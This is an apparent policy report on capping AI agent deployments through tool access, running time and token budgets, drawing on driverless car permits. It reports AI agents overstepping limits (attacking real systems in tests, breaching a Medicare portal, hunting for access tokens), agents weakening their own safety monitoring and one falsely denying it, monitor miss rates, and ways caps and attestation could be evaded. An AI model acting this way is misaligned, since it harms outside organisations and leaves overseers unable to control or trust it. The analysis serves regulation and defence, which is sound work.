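Benchmark tasks are usually more clearly defined than real work. METR's come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Naam's *The Most Important Charts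 in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

A cap derived from benchmarks might therefore be stricter than necessary for agents that do office work. It might not be too strict for hacking, because an attacker's program can often check immediately whether an attempt succeeded, as a benchmark does.

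The scores also lack a proper unit. A tonne is the same weight on any aircraft, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has steps of equal size. A cap that lowers a score by ten points may remove a minor ability from one model and a dangerous one from another. Regulators could partly avoid this problem by testing for specific dangerous abilities, as AISI does with its simulated network attacks.

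A cap on running time depends on the hourly rate of serious harm, which even a perfect measure of capability would not give, because benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the task. Most failures are harmless, and an agent may complete a task but leak a customer's data along the way. The tests usually run on isolated computers, where deleting a database harms nobody. METR doesn't publish even a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and a regulator might want failures to be a hundred times rarer than a 99 per cent horizon allows.

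A cap could also make an agent both less capable and more harmful. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new system and deletes each batch of old files before writing the new ones. If it reaches its token limit between the two steps, the company loses that batch, but a benchmark would score the run as an ordinary failure.

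## Evidence from driverless cars and AI agents in use

Driverless cars are the closest existing example of a regulated AI deployment. Their software learns from data how to interpret sensor readings, and California requires companies to get a permit that limits their vehicles to stated conditions before they can offer the public driverless rides. AI agents have no such permits, and most public evidence about their failures comes from incidents that developers disclosed, sometimes months later.

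### California's permit conditions

Under deployment rules that California first adopted in 2018, a manufacturer must declare its vehicles' operational design domain to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), including the areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day in which the vehicles can drive themselves. It must also list common conditions they can't handle, such as snow or fog, and certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in those conditions or outside the domain.

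This is stricter than most flight manual limitations, which a crew can physically exceed. However, the DMV relies on the manufacturer's certification and evidence. Unlike the FAA, whose pilots test new aircraft, it doesn't test the vehicles itself.

No design can prevent every departure from the domain. A car limited to light rain, for example, leaves its domain if the rain turns heavy halfway through a journey. The application must therefore describe what the car does next, such as handing control to a driver or stopping somewhere safe. The required actions in a reactor's technical specifications serve the same purpose.

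Some domains are very narrow. The permit that Mercedes-Benz received in 2023 let its car drive itself only on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. To enlarge a domain, a manufacturer must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. In 2025, the DMV approved a much larger territory for Waymo's robotaxis in the Bay Area and Southern California.

California's DMV adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026 that ended a ban on driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The adopted text still forbids deployment on any public road until the DMV has approved the manufacturer's application.

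CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that companies must also log 50,000 test miles for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy truck, before moving to the next permit stage. A heavy truck therefore needs a million miles before its first deployment, half of them driverless. Up to 400,000 can come from other states if the company drove them in a comparable operational design domain. An AI regulator could apply the same principle to test results from a different scaffold.

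A million miles of driving is too little to show that a truck design has a low death rate. US traffic causes roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a design that covered a million miles without killing anyone could still be more than 200 times as deadly as average traffic. The requirement is better at revealing common problems, such as minor collisions.

Some of the conditions don't come from a safety analysis of the vehicle. The California DMV bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their design domain. In its statement of reasons, the DMV explains that it wants to keep the trucks from making unnecessary detours through residential areas.

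### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, with immediate effect. It concluded that the vehicles were not safe to operate in public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the car pulled over. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. Its driverless service never returned to California, and General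 Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

The car was travelling at under 20 miles per hour on an ordinary city street, so its operational design domain offered little protection. After the collision it pulled over, which is normally a sensible response but made the injuries worse. The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl similarly worsened the accident there.

Suspension is a drastic penalty, and regulators may hesitate to use it. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the department can order limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather instead of asking for them, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, adds that local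 officials can keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies, and that police can cite the company for a moving violation. A regulator with similar powers over AI agents could withdraw one tool or shorten the permitted running time without shutting down a developer's whole service.

### A speed limit derived from sensor range

UN Regulation 157, which European countries and Japan apply, covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else. The regulation itself sets the outer limits of the operating domain, whereas in California the manufacturer proposes the domain. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, capped the speed at 60 kilometres per hour. An amendment raised the cap to 130 from January 2023.

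The system may switch on only if the driver requests it, is belted in and is available to take over. The system must also have passed its self-check, the data recorder must be working, and the road and weather must be suitable. The car checks these conditions before each activation. When it is about to leave the permitted conditions, it signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops. The recorder stores each activation and takeover request, so investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was driving.

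The permitted speed depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect an obstacle. The regulation requires at least 46 metres for 60 kilometres per hour and 150 metres for 130. The distance a car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 36.1 metres every second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 18 + 130 = 148 metres to stop, close to the required 150 metres. If fog cuts the sensors' range to 75 metres, the same formula gives a safe speed of 90 kilometres per hour.

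Engineers can calculate an operating limit for a driverless car, even though it relies on machine learning, because braking follows known physics. The calculation assumes that the software recognises an obstacle once the sensors have detected it. For an AI agent, nobody has an equation that links tool access or running time to whether the agent can be stopped safely.

### A test that was supposed to be isolated

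In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. One outside company had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

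Isolation was a starting condition of the test, in the sense of Criterion 2 of the reactor rules. As is usual when measuring hacking ability, the models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, which was acceptable only while they couldn't reach anyone. In minimum equipment list terms, one safeguard was out of service, and isolation, which was meant to compensate for it, had also failed.

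A reactor operator would have a surveillance requirement for a condition this important. The equivalent here would be a program that tries to contact an outside address before every run and cancels the run if it connects.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the models also encountered evidence that the network was real, and they differed in how they responded to it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

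Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. For this model, a clearly stated limit might have prevented harm even with the connection open.

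An internal research model tested at length whether the network was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy of the whole internet. The model stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Unlike a reactor with an unlisted fault, this agent apparently had no default way to reach a safe state.

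In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. Investigators of Chernobyl also changed their account of the causes as they learned more.

Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The screening system in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to the same mistake as the model, treating the targets as simulated.

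The incidents also bear on autonomy duration. A person who checked every two hours would have looked at each run between 5 and 17 times. That person might have accepted the model's explanation, as the monitor did, but would have had several chances to notice that the targets were real.

### When the conditions were as intended

The UK's AISI reported a different incident with Mythos 5 in August. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, but AISI has since changed this.

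Checking these runs against the plan would have found nothing wrong, because the conditions matched it. The mistake was in the plan, which gave a model without its usual safeguards more access than its behaviour justified. Regulators have to guard against mistaken plans as well as departures from them. The aircraft rules had a similar gap before Flight 587.

Newer models behave better in simulations of the Anthropic incidents. In one replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated this time.

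### The Medicare portal

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to attack anything. A case involving an OpenAI agent gives some reason for doubt. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency. On 19 June 2026 it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

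The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), called the information "not particularly sensitive".

The agent needed web access to do its job, so a rule that either allowed or forbade browsing would not have helped. A useful limit would have had to distinguish between reading a website and breaking into its server. It would also have had to apply during internal use, when developers may run models with fewer safeguards.

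OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach. It had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach occurred. It sent the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. By comparison, a US reactor operator must report urgent events within hours. The prime minister initially said that the breach had occurred on 18 July, a month later than the date in documents his government subsequently released.

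### Safeguards that stop working

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfactory explanation.

Even if the company is right about the motive, the effect is serious, because a limit on an agent's conduct is of little use if nobody can see that conduct. At Three Mile Island, routine work probably left the emergency valves closed, with no harmful intent. The false denial also means that an operator can't rely on an agent's own report that monitoring is on, so the evidence has to come from a system the agent cannot alter.

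Safeguards can also be off when no agent is involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A monthly test would have revealed the problem within weeks instead of eleven months if it was an oversight. If Anthropic chose to leave the filters off, a binding operating limit would have required it to get permission first.

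### How much of the safety case is limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, as low, up from very low in February. The report first argues that the models are unlikely to be able to do much covertly. Its later claims, about mitigation, are more tentative. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe if a model had an undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere.

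In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

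METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR (2026) had reached a similar position in May about an earlier report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

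A safety case that depends on a model's limited capability can become outdated quickly. The October review appeared 97 days after the report's cut-off date. At METR's latest estimate of the trend, the time horizon of the best public models grows by about 85 per cent in that time. A licence can cap the radioactive material in a small reactor, but an AI developer replaces its models every few months with more capable ones. As capability grows, the safety case has to rely more on safeguards and operating limits, which METR found less convincing.

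### The missing count of uneventful runs

Disclosed incidents, like recorded violations in aviation, give no failure rate without a count of the uneventful runs. AISI's 43 runs provide one such count. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth incident and searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The resulting rates differ enormously:

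| Runs counted | Runs with serious unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: one hacking exercise, with internet access | 9 of 43 (any action outside the scope) | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic: tests in which internet access was possible | 6 of 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic: wider search of tests and training | 7 of 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

The counts are consistent with each other. AISI ran a single model in conditions that made trouble likely, whereas most transcripts in the wider search probably offered no opportunity to attack anyone. A regulator would need the rate for a particular deployment configuration, because an average that includes millions of harmless runs can hide a dangerous combination of tools and tasks. Even the AISI figure is imprecise, since with 43 independent runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

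The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and its wider search ruled out only other cases that were at least as severe. Companies may know of cases that they haven't disclosed. Nolan (2026) reported that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had revealed it. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes everything it finds will therefore appear less safe than one that does neither.

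California avoids part of this problem by requiring driverless car companies to report both collisions and miles driven. For a cap on an agent's running time, the equivalent of miles would be hours. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs lasted one hour on average, the six runs with incidents would amount to about one incident run per 23,500 hours. At the 1 in 1,000 risk per run from the earlier example, the cap would be about 23.5 hours, or 235 hours if the runs averaged ten hours.

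## How caps on AI deployment could be measured and enforced

A cap of 23.5 hours limits an agent only if something counts the hours and stops the work when they run out. Developers already offer software that meters agents and cuts them off, but most of it is meant to help customers control their own costs and mistakes, and they can usually switch it off. A regulator would need meters that the people under the limit can't reset, and a way to check that the approved model is the one running.

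### Tool access: gateways and credentials

A permission gateway is a program that sits between the model and its tools. When the model requests an action, the gateway compares the request with a set of rules and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The gateway in *ActGov* (2026) limits the model to the fewest tools a task needs and applies further rules within that limit. In *Agentao* (2026), certain absolute prohibitions come before all other rules, so a broad permission can't override them. The gateway also reports its decisions as events. An inspector could read those events, or send forbidden requests to the gateway to see whether any get through.

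Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turned written company policies into gateway rules and tested them on simulated customer service. With the gateway, the share of the airline agent's changes to records that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. For a shop, it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. The 66.3 per cent figure depends on a strict reading of when customers must confirm a change, and a looser reading gives 36.8 per cent. The gateway decides in microseconds. It relies only on what the tools returned and what the customer wrote, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

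Writing the rules was harder than enforcing them. A language model drafted them from the policy, and one draft required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which blocked the two tools it needed to identify customers. The researchers' checking software found structural faults in 37 per cent of the draft airline rules and 13 per cent of the draft shop rules. A regulator would have to test a gateway's rules as well as the agent.

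Gateways can also block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues compared theirs with Progent, an earlier system that writes new rules for each task, on simulated banking jobs in which hidden instructions told the agent to send money to an attacker:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gateway | 0% | 70.8% |

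There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference between the two gateways in the last column could be due to chance. Most of Progent's failures came from requests that don't name the recipient's account, such as paying a bill "like last month", so rules based on the request couldn't exclude the attacker's account. The NOMOS gateway refused every payment to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the bank's policy allowed.

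A gateway can even make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple fixed checks raised the share of tasks an agent completed, because they stopped it from corrupting records in ways it could not repair.

A language model can check commands in place of fixed rules, and can judge commands that the rules don't cover, but it takes more time and computing. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such system, it lengthened runs by 74 per cent. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), each decision by a language model used about 3,300 tokens. The model got all 20 test cases right, but so did fixed rules that the researchers had designed together with the cases.

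Claude Code's auto mode uses a checker of this kind, a second model that screens actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

People may catch far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic check does. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. The testers were working on a practice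 project, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own code, but real users also approve 97 per cent of requests.

In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate for the automatic check than Anthropic had reported. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the rate was 81 per cent across 128 scenarios. One reason is that the check skips file edits inside the project. Anthropic considers these easy to review afterwards, but an agent that manages servers can change a live system by editing a file.

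If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to requiring the user to approve actions, or ends the run if it is unattended. Anthropic gives no calculation for either number.

A gateway on the user's own computer is only as secure as its settings. Restricted credentials move the check to the system the agent is trying to use. If a company gives its agent a read-only database account, the database will reject writes even if the gateway allows them. An inspector can ask the database's owner what the account is permitted to do. The agent might still find a more powerful credential. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that began searching files for other access tokens after a login error.

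### Autonomy duration: access that expires

Existing time limits don't always measure what a regulator would want to cap. In software from Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running programs, the time limit counts only the time agents spend working. That suits a customer paying for the work, but a cap on autonomy duration would have to count clock time, including waiting.

Docker's counters are also easy to reset. Each new session gets a fresh allowance, and restarting the server sets the count back to zero, even if the agent then resumes the same conversation.

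Access that expires would be harder to evade. Suppose a company's code store gives an agent a credential that lasts two hours. After that, the store rejects the agent's requests, even if the agent's own software has failed to track the time. A person has to approve a new credential before the agent can continue, and the store records who approved it and when. An inspector could reconstruct every unsupervised period from those records. Cloud services already issue temporary credentials for security reasons, but using them to enforce a regulator's cap is still only a proposed design.

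The expired credential cuts the agent off only from the service that issued it, so the agent could keep working on files on its own machine. The agent stops completely only if its access to the model expires too. Renewal must also require a person, for instance one holding a physical security key, because otherwise the operator could script a renewal every two hours.

That person might approve without looking. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of requests for single actions but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval. This suggests that users read the plans, and that a renewal request should set out what the agent intends to do in the next two hours. It doesn't show that they spot dangerous plans, since some users probably rejected plans because they preferred a different approach.

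### Inference budget: the provider's meter

Companies that host models already count tokens for billing. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. The platform adds up the cost of everything the agent does in a session, including parallel threads, and pauses the session at the limit. The customer sets the cap and can raise or remove it at any time, which a binding operating limit would have to prevent.

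Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of tokens that the model can see. The countdown is only advisory, but if it were combined with an enforced cap, it could give an agent the chance to save its work before the cut-off.

To check compliance, an inspector could start with the record that Claude Code's developer kit produces at the end of each run. According to Anthropic's developer guide, this record includes the tokens used, the cost, a session number and whether the run hit a limit.

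Adding up those records across a whole job is harder. Some caps cover more than one session. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*, for example, describes a monthly spending limit for an organisation's work with Claude in shared chat channels. But the organisation could get around the cap by opening a second account or using another provider.

Resellers make users harder to count. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models under the intermediary's own credentials. A model's developer may see a reseller's thousand users as one customer, and may count a person with accounts at ten resellers ten times. A regulator that wanted a total for each job would have to make providers verify who their users are and share the counts.

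The token counts may be wrong. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three methods for auditing token bills. A provider could evade one of them while overstating its hidden reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469 per cent, which would raise a $100 bill to about $1,569. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by about 51 per cent, partly because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

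All three methods relied on evidence that the provider supplied or could influence. Hoque and colleagues studied providers that wanted to inflate their token counts, but a provider evading a cap would understate them. Customers have reason to object to an inflated bill, but under a cap both provider and customer might prefer a low count. Billing helps the inspector somewhat, because a provider that hid half of a customer's tokens would have to forgo the revenue or keep a second set of accounts.

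### When the wrong model is running

Accurate metering is of little use if the model being metered is not the approved one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published versions. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three resellers. Eleven failed an identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

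Providers that substitute a model usually run a cheaper one to save money, but an operator trying to evade a safety approval might run a more capable model than the approved one. Discrepancies can also come from providers' mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing the most likely next token. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

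An outsider who sees only a model's answers can't reliably identify the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software-only method works in general against a determined provider. The provider can swap in a different model for a random subset of requests, or recognise the test questions and send those to the right model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many stronger methods need access to the model's internal workings or the provider's cooperation.

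The right model can still run with the wrong settings. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent compared customers with a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A test of which model was running would not have revealed the error, so inspectors also have to check the prompts, tools and supporting software.

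### Recomputing a sample of answers

An inspector with a trusted copy of the model can rerun some of the same requests and compare the results, but these may differ even if the operator is honest. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and how busy it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

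Their method allows for this noise. A model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the provider and the inspector start from the same random seed, they choose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time, and the inspector can compare the remaining mismatches with those that occur when a provider runs the model honestly. The method costs the provider nothing extra. With 300 tokens, it almost perfectly detected a provider that had compressed the model to save money. Subtler changes, such as slightly more randomness in the choice of tokens, were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips.

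*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removed most of the noise. If the provider records its hardware, its software and how many requests the chip was processing together, an inspector can usually reproduce the calculation exactly. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to store one extra number per step. A few software components still produced random variations. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced a small model's calculations for several types of NVIDIA chip without using any of those chips.

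These demonstrations used models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For a closed model, the developer would have to give the inspector a copy of the weights or let the inspector work in a secure facility. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. But at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues quote for a fairly small model, proving a single 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

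*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a less demanding compromise, in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal activity before learning which parts the inspector will check.

Recomputation shows that the provider did the declared work correctly. It can't show that the provider did no other work.

### A signed statement from the chip

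Hardware attestation gives the inspector evidence from the chip instead of the operator. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key the manufacturer built into it. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes an NVIDIA report with 64 such records, covering components such as the chip's built-in software and its configuration. The inspector's request includes a new random number, so the operator can't send an old report.

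To enforce a deployment cap, the approved software would have to include the gateway and the token meter as well as the model. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that this software could also add a summary of each workload to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Using attestation to enforce operating limits is still at the design stage, but Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use it to show that they can't read users' conversations with AI. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), AISI has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using similar hardware features.

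The protected mode that makes attestation useful no longer reduces output much if the software is well configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight NVIDIA chips with this mode on and off. The mode reduced output by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure. They didn't test whether the protection resists attack.

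In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged that attestation needed more research before regulators could rely on it, mainly because it didn't yet work across several chips. The eight-chip results largely resolve that problem for running models. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's newer Rubin system extends the protection to 72 chips.

The hashes describe the software at start-up, and someone may alter it later. They may also leave out a setting that matters, which Gloria Z considers perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. Even accurate hashes may describe unsuitable software. In May 2026 a community audit, *Is private inference real yet?*, found a service whose attested software let the operator log in.

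The operator could also run a second, unmonitored system on the same machine, and the chip's report on the approved system would still be accurate. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, hiding 1 per cent of the computation this way would amount to running 100 chips in secret. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could forge reports for chips that don't exist.

### Hosted, internal and downloaded models

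Caps are easiest to enforce on hosted models because the provider measures usage and can cut off a customer, and the regulator has only a modest number of large providers to inspect. But the customer often runs the scaffold, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. The provider then sees that the model has requested a tool called "send", but not whether that tool sends a message to a colleague or transfers money to a stranger.

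A developer that uses its own model is both provider and customer, so there is no invoice to check the token count against, and the staff who want more computation may work beside those who measure it. Internal controls can still be useful. Anthropic's automatic check stopped one of the company's own agents from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and deleting hundreds of chips' worth of training jobs. But Anthropic decides whether to keep the check on. An outside inspector would have to recompute a random sample of the declared work and compare the total with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic. Gloria Z notes that training and running a model leave different patterns in both.

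When people download a model, only they can measure how much they use it. In principle, chips could enforce limits, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that most hardware doesn't yet have full controls of this kind.

The chipmaker NVIDIA proposes a middle option between hosting a model and releasing its weights. The developer sends encrypted weights to a customer's own data centre, where they run only in an environment that both sides can verify. The developer could include a usage meter in that environment, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights unencrypted.

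A regulator would still have some influence over published models. Many people use them through hosting companies, which could apply caps as other providers do. Outside services can also limit what any agent does with an account. For example, a bank can cap daily payments without knowing which model requested them. Neither measure would stop someone from running an agent on their own computers to hack systems without permission.

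### A constructed specification for a coding agent

The following example is constructed. A company uses a hosted agent to fix faults in its software. The agent works on a copy of the code, can run up to 20 model calls at once and has no access to the live customer database. The developer tested this arrangement on jobs of up to 10 million tokens. In the form of a reactor's technical specifications, its operating limits might be:

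| Entry | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | At most 10 million tokens per job, including helper agents. After a breach, the company stops all jobs until the regulator lets it resume | Partly safety: the highest tested value, but not a known danger point |
| Automatic cut-off | The provider stops new work at 9.1 million tokens | Safety: calculated from the hard limit |
| Tool access | The agent may edit the copy and run tests. It has no credential for the live database | Safety: the tests assumed this |
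| Renewed approval | A person approves the agent's plan every two hours | Arbitrary |
| Logging | Every tool request reaches a log that the agent cannot alter | Safety: reviewers rely on it to find what the gateway misses |
| Time to restore logging | 30 minutes, after which the agent saves its work and stops | Arbitrary |
| Scheduled test | Every five minutes, a program sends a harmless forbidden request and confirms that the gateway refuses it and the log records it | Safety for the test; the exact interval is arbitrary |
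| Changes | A new model, tool, credential or gateway rule needs the regulator's approval. The company must evaluate other changes in writing | Safety for the rule; the dividing line is a judgement |

The gap between the cut-off and the hard limit has the same purpose as the gap between a reactor's trip setting and its safety limit. The provider's meter counts a call only when it finishes. If 20 calls are under way and each can use 40,000 tokens, the job can overshoot the cut-off by 800,000 tokens. The agent needs another 100,000 to save its work and write a summary. With a hard limit of 10 million, the cut-off is therefore 10 million − 800,000 − 100,000 = 9.1 million tokens.

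The log has to be on a separate server that the agent has no credentials for, because OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring. The 30 minutes allowed for repairing the log is a guess at how long staff would need. To derive the limit from risk, the developer would need to know how often the agent attempts serious unauthorised actions. If it attempted one every 2,000 hours on average, and the regulator accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attempt during each logging failure, the limit would be 12 minutes. The accepted chance would still be a policy choice, as it is for reactors.

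The test has to be frequent because the 30-minute repair deadline starts only when a test finds the fault. A broken log would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average with a daily test, but for only two and a half minutes with a test every five minutes. Testing a standby pump wears it out, but this test uses almost no resources, so the company has little reason to run it less often.

The rule on changes requires approval for a new model even if every other setting stays the same, because a newer model can do more with 10 million tokens. If the machines support attestation, the inspector can compare the hashes of the running model, gateway and meter with the approved ones. An unapproved change would show up as a mismatch, but only if the hashes also cover the file containing the caps.
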